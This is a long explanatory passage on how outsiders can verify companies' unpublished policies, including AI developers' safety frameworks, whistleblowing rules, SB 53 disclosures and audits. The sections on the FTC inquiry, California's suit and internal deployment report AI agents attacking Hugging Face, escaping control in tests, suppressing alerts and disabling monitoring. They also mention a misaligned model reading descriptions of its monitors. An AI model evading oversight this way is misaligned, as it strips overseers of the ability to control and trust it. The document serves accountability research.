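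Staff must also believe that the survey is anonymous. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested this in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), using telephone surveys of workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. When interviewers asked directly, 9.9% of workers reported threatening behaviour, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. For other workers, the researchers automatically recorded a random share of the "no" answers as complaints, so a manager who saw a complaint under a worker's name couldn't tell whether she had made it.

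This method raised reports of threats by 45%, of physical harassment by 290% and of sexual harassment by 271%. After removing the complaints that the method added, those increases imply rates of about 14%, 6% and 7% respectively. The direct questions had therefore missed most of the physical and sexual harassment that workers were willing to report under better protection. The result comes from one company and concerns harassment, so the gap may be smaller for a missing signature. But a worker who could lose her job for reporting either has the same reason to keep quiet.

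The investor can correct for the added complaints. Suppose she surveys 200 workers at Corran Cells, and the software changes one in five "no" answers to "yes" but never changes a "yes". If *t* is the share who really answered yes, the recorded share is *t* + 0.2(1 − *t*). When 36% of the recorded answers are yes, *t* is 20%. The protection widens the margin of error to about eight percentage points, from under six for a direct question. She also can't use an individual "yes" as evidence about a particular batch.

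Managers can distort a survey without changing the answers. They can leave out the night shift and the contractors, or hold the survey in the week after a bonus. They can have supervisors hand out the forms and tell staff that the factory might lose its biggest customer if the score is bad. A form that asks for job title, shift and years of service may reveal who filled it in. Managers can also choose harmless questions, such as whether staff agree that safety is important, and publish that 96% agreed.

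The investor should therefore write the questions herself and contact workers on their own phones, outside working hours. She should check the list of names against payroll and the contractors' records, and report how many people on each shift answered so readers can judge the risk of non-response bias. She can also ask whether anyone told staff how to answer, with the same protection she used for the question about missing forms.

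## What insiders, courts and regulators can reveal

Corran Cells can refuse to show anyone CS-14 or the haulage invoices. It has less control over a technician who copies the standard before she resigns, a judge who orders the company to produce it, or a regulator who demands it. These people can obtain documents the firm would never show a visitor, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

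### Checking a leaked document

Suppose a former technician sends a journalist a file labelled "CS-14, revision 3", in which clause 31 lets the factory manager skip the heat test when an order is late. The file may be the genuine policy, a draft the company rejected, or a forgery by someone with a grudge.

The journalist can start with the metadata, the hidden information in a file about its author and editing dates. Metadata is mainly useful for catching careless forgers, for example if a file dated 2022 mentions a product the company launched in 2024. An original email is better evidence than a loose attachment because many companies' mail servers add a digital signature to each outgoing message. An expert can use the signature to check that the message came from the company's domain and that nobody has altered it since.

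The journalist also needs a second source who got the document by a different route. If the night-shift supervisor has his own copy and the two match exactly, a forger would have to have fooled or recruited both people. A colleague who has only heard about clause 31 from the technician does not corroborate the document. If Corran Cells has registered a hash of the standard, the journalist can use it to confirm the text, but only if the technician also copied the random string that was hashed with it.

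Then she asks the company for comment, quoting the clause and asking whether it is in force. If the company replies that the file is a draft it never adopted, she can ask for the adopted version. If it apologises for the clause, it has confirmed the clause is real. A reply of "We do not comment on leaked documents" is almost no evidence either way. She should quote the clause rather than send the file, because some companies give each recipient a slightly different copy to trace leaks.

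Even with a genuine copy, she would need emails, logs or witnesses to find out whether anyone followed the policy.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs, over time. On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox reported that departing employees risked losing vested equity unless they signed a highly restrictive agreement. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's description of the agreement, which barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Outsiders who had heard few complaints from former staff therefore could not have known that some had agreed not to criticise the company.

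Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

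On 22 May, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper published documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Her article, which the website North County Cruisers reproduces, describes three documents that executives had signed.

| Document | Who signed for OpenAI | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Leavers had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep vested equity |
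| Non-disclosure agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Severe limits on what leavers could say, in exchange only for equity they had already vested |
| Incorporation papers of the company that handles the equity, dated 10 April 2023 | Altman | Power to cancel vested equity, and to decide which employees could sell theirs |

The signatures are strong evidence that OpenAI had formally adopted these terms, but they don't prove that Altman knew about them, since a chief executive may sign a long legal document without reading it. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

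The leaked correspondence also shows how the company used the terms. In two cases, departing employees had seven days to sign. When one of them asked for another week, a representative refused. Another former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice. The company then sent him new documents, which said that if he didn't sign, he could not take part in future tender events, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can turn their shares into cash.

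A person barred from those sales might wait years for another chance. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity could therefore be literally true even though the company had threatened to make someone's equity almost useless to him. When Vox asked about this threat, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", which did not address who could sell. According to Fortune (2024), earlier sales had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors. OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that current and former employees could now take part equally.

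On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. A CNBC report on NBC Los Angeles's website and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) both quote the message, so two newsrooms had seen it. The company apologised, promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard papers, and released former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

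By August, the company described the change more broadly. A spokesperson replying to a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley said that in May OpenAI had voided the provisions for "all current and former employees", according to Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI may have dropped the exception for mutual agreements, or the spokesperson may have overlooked it. The simplest check would be to ask a former employee with a mutual agreement whether the company had released them from the provisions.

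Whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting concerns to regulators. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes their letter of 1 July. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, says nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted. OpenAI has since published its policy on raising concerns, and California's SB 53 now protects some AI developers' staff who report serious dangers.

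### Why leaks are a biased sample

People rarely risk their jobs to leak a dull policy that everyone follows. A journalist who has received ten leaked safety policies, all of them bad, has therefore learned about those ten firms but very little about firms in general. Leakers are also disproportionately people who are angry or have already left the firm. They choose which pages to copy, and might send a clause but leave out a later revision that deleted it.

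An absence of leaks is hard to interpret when staff have signed agreements like OpenAI's. As an invented example, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a firm ignores its safety policy. Suppose also that, where former staff are free to talk, at least one would complain publicly at 60% of firms that ignore their policy and at no other firms. If she hears no complaint, her estimate falls to about 15%. But if exit agreements cut that 60% to 5%, her estimate falls only to 29%. She should therefore ask a firm for its standard exit agreement before she treats the silence of its former staff as reassuring.

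Removing a ban on criticism doesn't release staff from their duty of confidentiality. In June 2024, after OpenAI announced its changes, 11 of its current and former employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that the signers gave few details. A reader can't tell from such a letter how serious the undisclosed problems are.

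### What lawsuits bring out

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. A cyclist suing Corran Cells over a battery fire could obtain every revision of CS-14, the exceptions log and the emails from the night the batch shipped. These records could show whether the policy existed, what it required, who adopted it and whether staff followed it. A judge can also penalize a company that hides or destroys documents, a risk the company doesn't face when it refuses a journalist's request.

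The public may see very little of this material. Judges often order the parties to keep internal documents confidential, and most cases settle before trial. A journalist may find only the passages that one side's lawyers quoted in a public filing, and the lawyers will have picked the most damaging ones.

Many suits also end before discovery begins, because the judge agrees with the company that the plaintiff's allegations, even if true, would not show that it broke the law. In securities fraud cases, where investors claim that a company misled them, a 1995 statute generally blocks discovery until the judge has ruled on the company's request to dismiss. To survive that request, the investors must already have specific facts about what was false and strong grounds for believing that the company knew or was reckless. They therefore need some inside evidence before they can use discovery to get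 more, and they often rely on former employees or documents from another lawsuit.

Investors in the jewellery retailer Signet found evidence in another lawsuit against the company, in which nearly 200 employees had described sexual harassment and discrimination in sworn declarations. When the declarations became public, Signet's share price fell by 8.3%, and shareholders sued over what the company had said about its workplace. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion For Judgment On The Pleadings* (2019) describes how Signet tried to end the shareholders' suit by arguing that its code of conduct was too general for investors to rely on.

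### Promises too vague to be false

American courts call this kind of general statement puffery. A company that says it has "the highest ethical standards" has not stated a fact that anyone can check, and judges assume that a reasonable investor would not buy shares because of that claim.

In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a pension fund sued HP after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over breaches of the company's ethics code. HP had publicised the code and its commitment to high standards. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the code was aspirational. It set out how HP's people should behave without claiming that they all did, so Hurd's misconduct didn't make it false. The judges also worried about making companies liable for every breach of a code that disclosure rules practically oblige them to have.

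The health insurer Cigna told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. After the government penalised Cigna for serious failings in its Medicare business, shareholders sued. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case. It noted that Cigna had described the rules as numerous and complex, which suggested caution about how well it was complying. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2019) observes that the decision in effect guides companies on how to word such claims.

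The judges contrasted Cigna's statements with those in *Meyer v. JinkoSolar*, which the same court decided in 2014. JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, had told investors about its pollution-control equipment and the teams that monitored waste around the clock. Investors alleged that these measures were already failing to prevent serious pollution. The court let the case go ahead because a description that specific would reassure an investor that the measures were working reasonably well.

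Signet's code was also more specific than Cigna's. It said the company based employment decisions solely on merit and disciplined staff for misconduct. In June 2019, the judge allowed the shareholders' case to continue. She held that *Singh v. Cigna* did not protect every code of conduct from such claims, and that Signet's code directly conflicted with the alleged conduct. Signet had also cited its policies when it publicly responded to the accusations. A statement that would be puffery in a brochure may become a factual assurance when a company uses it to deny a specific allegation.

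Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen report that Signet later settled for $240 million. The settlement also covered claims about its customer loans, so the sum doesn't measure what the code cost the company. A settlement also isn't a finding that the code was false. They add that since *Singh v. Cigna* some courts have allowed suits over even quite vague statements, so the outcome is hard to predict from the wording alone.

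A company can win on this ground without showing that it followed its policy. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether the statement could have misled anyone. HP won even though its chief executive had broken the company's code.

### What regulators can compel

A regulator can demand documents before it decides whether to sue, so unlike investors, it doesn't need inside evidence first. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove intent to deceive. The policy can be unpublished, because a false description of it can still mislead consumers.

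The FTC's 2017 case against the taxi-app company Uber concerned the company's public description of its internal controls. In 2014, after press reports that employees had looked up customers' journeys, Uber said it had a "strict policy" against employees viewing riders' and drivers' data without a legitimate business reason. It also said that specialists continually monitored this access. According to the FTC's complaint, Uber built an automated monitoring system but stopped using it within a year, and for more than nine months afterwards it rarely monitored access. Uber settled and agreed to independent audits of its privacy programme for 20 years.

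Uber had said that it monitored access on an ongoing basis, so the FTC could compare that statement with what Uber's staff had done, without arguing about whether the policy was "strict". If Corran Cells advertises only a "strict internal safety policy", the FTC would have much more trouble proving deception, unless the company turned out to have no policy.

The SEC can bring similar cases over what firms tell investors. In March 2024, it announced settlements with two investment advisers over false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had said it used clients' personal data to improve its investment predictions, but the SEC found it had no such capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the findings. Both cases were about what a product could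 do, but the same reasoning would apply to an adviser that falsely told clients it tested every AI model before use.

#### The inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The inquiry followed several incidents in which the companies' AI systems acted beyond their instructions, including an attack by OpenAI models on the AI platform Hugging Face. A senior FTC official told ABC News that the agency was looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (The Pulse of NH, 2026).

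Two weeks later, the agency confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a report by the news site Axios that the FTC wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the demands also cover some marketing materials, and that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. With both the marketing and the internal records, the FTC could compare the two, as it did in the Uber case.

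A subpoena is a request for evidence, and when the FTC confirmed the inquiry, it had not said whether it had found any violations. The incidents don't prove deception, since a developer can follow an inadequate policy exactly and still have an accident. To prove deception, the FTC would have to identify a misleading statement, such as a claim that the company isolated its models during tests when it knew that some could reach the internet. An unfairness case would instead depend on the harm to consumers, and the FTC could win one without establishing whether the company had followed its own policy.

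If the FTC doesn't bring a case, the public may also learn little from the inquiry, because the agency would generally keep the documents it obtained confidential. As with Safe Harbor, the absence of a case would be weak evidence that the companies' claims were true.

### Asking for a claim that can be wrong

A specific claim is easier to check because an outsider knows what would disprove it, and easier to enforce for the same reason.

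| What Corran Cells might say | What would disprove it | Prospects for a deception case |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety comes first" | Hardly anything | Very poor |
| "We have a strict internal safety policy" | Proof that no written policy exists | Poor if there is any policy at all |
| "We heat-test cells from every batch before it ships" | One batch that shipped untested | Much better, especially if many batches did |

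When a company replaces a specific sentence on its website with a vague one, its practice may have changed, or its lawyers may have advised the new wording because of *Singh v. Cigna*. A journalist should quote the old sentence to the company and ask whether it is still true. If the company won't repeat the claim, she can report that it declined to.

A large customer can write the website's statement about testing every batch into its purchase contract, along with a right to inspect the test records. If a batch then ships untested, Corran Cells has broken the contract, and the customer doesn't have to prove intent to deceive.

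## Checking unpublished AI safety policies

AI developers publish some of their safety rules and keep the rest inside the company. The main public document is the safety framework, which describes the model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. With each major model, these companies also publish a system card, a report on the model's testing, risks and safeguards.

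The unpublished part of a framework includes much of what staff need to apply it, such as detailed test procedures, the security around a model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy), and the rules for using a model inside the company before its release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found that the public text sometimes lacks even basic points, such as numerical thresholds and who has the authority to make decisions. Its researchers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

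Even when a published framework is incomplete, outsiders can compare its editions to see whether a company has retreated from a promise. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. If those pledges had been in an internal manual, the companies could have deleted them without outsiders noticing.

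### Grades from public evidence and a questionnaire

For the Summer 2026 edition of the index, the institute collected public evidence on 37 indicators and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on an American school scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+.

Five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The five that answered took the top five places and averaged 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the others. Companies with better policies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the graders more evidence to reward, and taking part is one of the indicators. xAI, which had answered the previous questionnaire, fell from fourth place to seventh. Its practices may have got worse, or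 the graders may have had less evidence to assess.

The number of participants has not grown recently. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five of the eight companies covered by the index's previous edition took part.

The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It also says that a company with poor practices is hard to distinguish from one that discloses little. The index is therefore good evidence of what companies claim but much weaker evidence of what they do.

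Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add their own controls. A reader who distrusts the grades can still use the companies' answers, which the institute publishes in full. Journalists can also quote these dated answers back to the companies later.

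### Whistleblowing policies

Employees are often the first to see that a developer is ignoring its own rules, so a good policy on reporting concerns makes the company's other claims easier to check. The index found large differences in how much of these policies outsiders can read.

| Company | What it says it has | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A policy on raising concerns | The policy |
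| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework, and a broader internal whistleblowing policy | Only the first |
| Meta | A Whistleblower and Complaint Policy | A summary in its code of conduct |
| Google DeepMind | A policy it described in the questionnaire | Google's code of conduct |
| xAI | Protections it described in the 2025 questionnaire | A short statement |
| Alibaba Cloud | Whistleblower rules and procedures | A mention in the group's code of ethics |
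| Mistral | A "formalized whistleblower policy" | That statement |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | The institute found no statement | Nothing |

The first of the five claims is that a policy exists. Publication settles this for OpenAI and for one of Anthropic's two policies. Meta's policy very probably exists too, since the company gives its title and says that all its personnel can read it, so an employee could easily expose a lie. The questionnaire asked companies with a private policy why they keep it private. Meta described its policy but gave no reason.

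For the second claim, about what the text says, the institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 features. Google averaged 5.6, between OpenAI's 5.4 and Anthropic's 5.7, but Google's score is based largely on its own description of a policy that the public can't read. In 2026, Google DeepMind told the institute only that nothing had changed since the previous year.

One of the 29 features is protection for staff who go to the press after other channels have failed. Google scored 10, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0. Readers can check the OpenAI and Anthropic scores against the companies' policies and dispute them, but they have to take Google's score on trust. Transparency International UK also gave arms manufacturers credit for private material, but its researchers read original documents. If a rater accepts a description instead, a company can score higher by keeping an imperfect policy private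 than by publishing it.

The low scores also need careful reading, because the institute gave zero wherever it had no information. All nine companies scored zero for watching for retaliation for a year after an investigation ends, though some may do this without having told anyone.

The third claim is that a company has formally adopted its policy. OpenAI's policy is dated 12 January 2026, and Anthropic says it released the current version of its published policy to staff in February. Meta told the institute that it was still developing a protocol for handling reports that its safety framework had been breached, yet it scored 10 for protecting people who make such reports. Its existing policy may already cover them, but readers can't confirm this without seeing the policy.

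A company's treatment of critics is some evidence for or against the fourth claim, that it follows the policy. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director who wrote a memoir about the company. After an emergency arbitration ruling, she faces a $50,000 fine each time she promotes the book or disparages Meta. The institute concluded that this undermines Meta's reasonable scores for its written policy. But her dispute is about a memoir, so it doesn't establish that Meta would punish an engineer who reported a dangerous model through the official channel.

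California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 provide a simpler test because they require an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and monthly updates to the person who reports one. An engineer who has filed a report knows whether the updates arrive, and an anonymous survey could collect answers from all the staff who have used the channel.

Outsiders have almost no evidence of whether the policies work. They would need to know how many reports staff made, what the company did about them, and whether the people who made them suffered for it. No company earned any points for measuring such results.

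In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign with other whistleblowing and AI organisations, asking AI companies to publish both their whistleblowing policies and these results. The campaigners argued that a whistleblowing policy consists of procedures and legal guarantees and contains no trade secrets. They are right that publishing it would do a company little harm, so withholding it should count against a company more than withholding details of its computer security.

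Earlier that summer, the Future of Life Institute had found that only one of seven companies, OpenAI, had published its full policy. Anthropic has since published its own, but SB 53 took effect in the meantime, so the campaign may not be the reason. AIWI supported the institute's research on these policies, so the scores and the campaign are not fully independent.

### A framework that is "fully implemented"

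The questionnaire also asked how much of its safety framework each company had put into practice. Only Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented". Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", but neither named the missing parts, although the question asked for them. OpenAI answered that implementation was in progress, and Z.ai had no published framework.

These answers are a poor basis for ranking the companies, since OpenAI may just have read the question more strictly. Google DeepMind also qualified its answer, saying that all the policies, processes and safeguards "required by the policy and the risks we have detected" were operational. If its tests missed a dangerous capability, that statement would still be true even if safeguards against that capability were absent.

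Parts of the framework are also hard to breach. In another answer, Google DeepMind quoted a paragraph about models that pose a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety, which includes the words "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". Because this commits the company only to an aim, it arguably wouldn't breach the framework if it intended to share the information but didn't.

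An auditor would also have to settle which models count as "new" before testing anything. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and that the model card summary did not mention them. It explained that the last "new" flagship model under its framework was the earlier 3.0 Pro. Yet it linked to the card for 3.1 Pro as its "last release of a new model" to support its answer on implementation, though this may be loose wording.

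The auditor could then treat the framework like clause 12 of CS-14. She would list every firm commitment in version 3.1, set aside the aims, and agree with the company on what record each commitment should leave. She would also need a list of every model the company had trained, substantially changed or put into wide internal use since that version took effect. Computing records are a better source for this list than press releases, which omit any model the company never announced.

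She could probably check every model, as there would be few enough of them. For each one, she would compare the dates of the tests, the decision and the release, find out who made the decision, and repeat some tests on the version the public received. A single model released before its required tests were finished would disprove "fully implemented". Google DeepMind had only recently published version 3.1 when it answered, so a clean result then would have covered a very short period.

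### What the law makes public

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the law requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bans misleading statements about their compliance. A false answer to the institute's questionnaire might therefore break the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. Companies sign the voluntary EU Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

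| | What the public gets | What an authority gets | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; reports of serious incidents | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act | The framework | Reports of serious incidents | New York state officials |
| EU Code | Summaries, where needed to deal with serious risks | The framework, and a report on each model that covers its internal use | The EU's AI Office |

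SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This rule is useful because an outsider can see where the gaps are and a regulator can later ask for the missing passages. The European summaries can also leave out sensitive details, and New York allows redactions.

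These laws mostly help after a model is released. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe has no pre-release check and that the American government's review is voluntary. An ordinary reader can confirm that a framework is online and compare it with the system cards, but the summaries about internal use go to the state.

SB 53 also lets each company decide most of what its framework says, so the company's lawyers have the same reason to prefer vague wording as they do in statements to investors. This may be partly why numerical thresholds are rare, though the risks are also hard to measure.

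### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has used OpenAI's public documents to accuse the company of breaking SB 53. Its first complaint, in February 2026, was about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity risk, though OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Midas argued that under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating required extra safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have added them.

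OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". According to the system card, the safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability, but also said it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

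An outsider can compare the two documents and decide which reading is more natural. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did so and found nothing ambiguous. But even someone who accepts OpenAI's reading needs its internal test results to know whether the model was exempt. OpenAI could have avoided part of the dispute by clarifying the framework before the release, as Midas pointed out. Instead, it explained its interpretation of the rule in the same document where it applied the rule.

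The second complaint is about missing risk tiers. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. Under it, the company assesses each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assigns a risk tier from one to three in each category. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the system cards for the next three releases (GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra) contained no tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but Midas says that the older framework does not assess loss of control.

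OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

The missing tiers are good evidence that OpenAI did not publish them, but weaker evidence that it never assigned them, since it could have done so in an internal file. A court would have to decide whether an internal file satisfies the law. However, the dispute concerns only twelve numbers, four for each release, and OpenAI could publish them with the dates it assigned them. If it has them, this would take very little effort and reveal nothing about how to attack or copy a model, so its failure to publish them should count heavily against it.

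No regulator or court appears to have ruled on either complaint. In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's allegation that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public.

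IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The state seeks $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful as well as misleading practices, so the state might still allege a breach of SB 53, but the suit does not show that Midas was right.

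According to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI itself counted over 80 times when it lost control of its agents in tests. Outsiders could not have learned this from system cards, and the suit has already made it public. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI developer has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

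### Models in use before release

Outsiders know least about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release. After the Hugging Face attack in July, Tyler Johnston, the founder of Midas, and Calvin compared the reported behaviour with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Both told Fortune (2026) that an internally deployed model seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk, at which the framework requires safeguards before development continues. They did not have the company's test results, and could apply the public threshold only because the models had attacked another company.

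The Future of Life Institute asked about internal deployment in its questionnaire. One of the five companies said its formal requirements for broad internal use were less strict than those for public release. OpenAI described a monitoring system that runs across all its standard internal deployments of coding agents, reads their full conversations and reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions.

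A monitoring system can exist and still fail. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's October admission that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It isn't clear whether the system OpenAI had described to the institute covered these agents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company has asked the state to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

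Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal deployments companies should disclose. They propose a list in four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal models relate to public ones, how they score on tests of AI research skill, and what share of the company's internal computing they use.
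- **Usage:** which tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safeguards:** what monitoring is in place, and whether the company has tried to get a model to fool it.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

The list covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if the public can use it too. This is sensible because a model that helps train its successor can do damage inside the company whether or not customers can also use it.

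Companies have good reasons to object to some of these disclosures. A rival could infer from figures on computing that a new model is coming, or speed up its own research in response to them. A detailed account of the safeguards could help an attacker. It could also help a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, because the model might read the description of the system that monitors it.

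Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can publish short summaries, delay releasing sensitive facts, and give the details to regulators or to outside experts under confidentiality agreements. To limit the cost of testing, they suggest reporting scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They concede that a company could still be embarrassed if a regulator dislikes what it reads. The risk of embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, since disclosure is meant to reveal such problems.

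Some developers are prepared to fight disclosure in court. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) describes xAI's challenge to a different law, which requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data. xAI argued that its datasets are trade secrets and "valuable precisely because they are not public". That argument is plausible for a dataset, which a rival could copy, but much less plausible for most of the governance list, because a competitor gains little from knowing that a company forbids its models to change their own weights, or that 300 employees have access.

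The most useful items on the list are those that leave records. If a developer says that a human expert reviews every change to its training code, an outside expert could draw a random sample from the full log of changes, as with the battery forms, and check that each sampled change has a recorded review. She could publish the result without revealing any of the code.

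## Judging AI safety audits whose process or report is not public

Suppose an AI developer writes on its website that "our safety practices were independently audited", but publishes neither the report nor the auditor's name. A reader can conclude only that the developer claims to have had some kind of outside review. The auditor may have read documents for two days or interviewed staff for six months, and may have found the practices poor.

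The sentence could even refer to a check that had little to do with AI. Companies often hire firms to audit their computer security against standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that some leading AI developers do this too, but that audits of the risks specific to AI are far less developed. An auditor could therefore approve a company's handling of customer data without checking whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

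Knowing the auditor's name is useful because readers can ask her to confirm the company's description of the audit. Endorsing a false description could damage her reputation, though her contract may stop her from correcting it. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind frequently mentioned outside assessors without naming them.

### The case for confidential audits

Brundage and colleagues want outside experts to examine a developer's non-public information and publish conclusions that other people can rely on. They argue that transparency alone isn't enough, for several reasons. Some details, such as how a safeguard works, should stay secret because they would help an attacker. Others, such as training logs, mean little to a reader without expert help. A developer that chooses what to publish can also soften or omit a bad test result. And it may use its most dangerous systems only internally or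 offer them only to selected customers, so outsiders who test the public product would miss them.

This is a good argument for adding audits to publication, but not for publishing less. Brundage and colleagues themselves think that legitimate reasons fall far short of explaining all the current gaps in reporting. A company that could safely publish its whistleblowing policy should do so rather than pay someone to vouch for it.

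### The four AI Assurance Levels

The main proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* is a four-grade scale, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's claims.

| Level | What the auditor can see | Reliance on the company's word | Scope | What the audit cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents, over weeks or a few months | Heavy | Usually one system | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, deliberate concealment |
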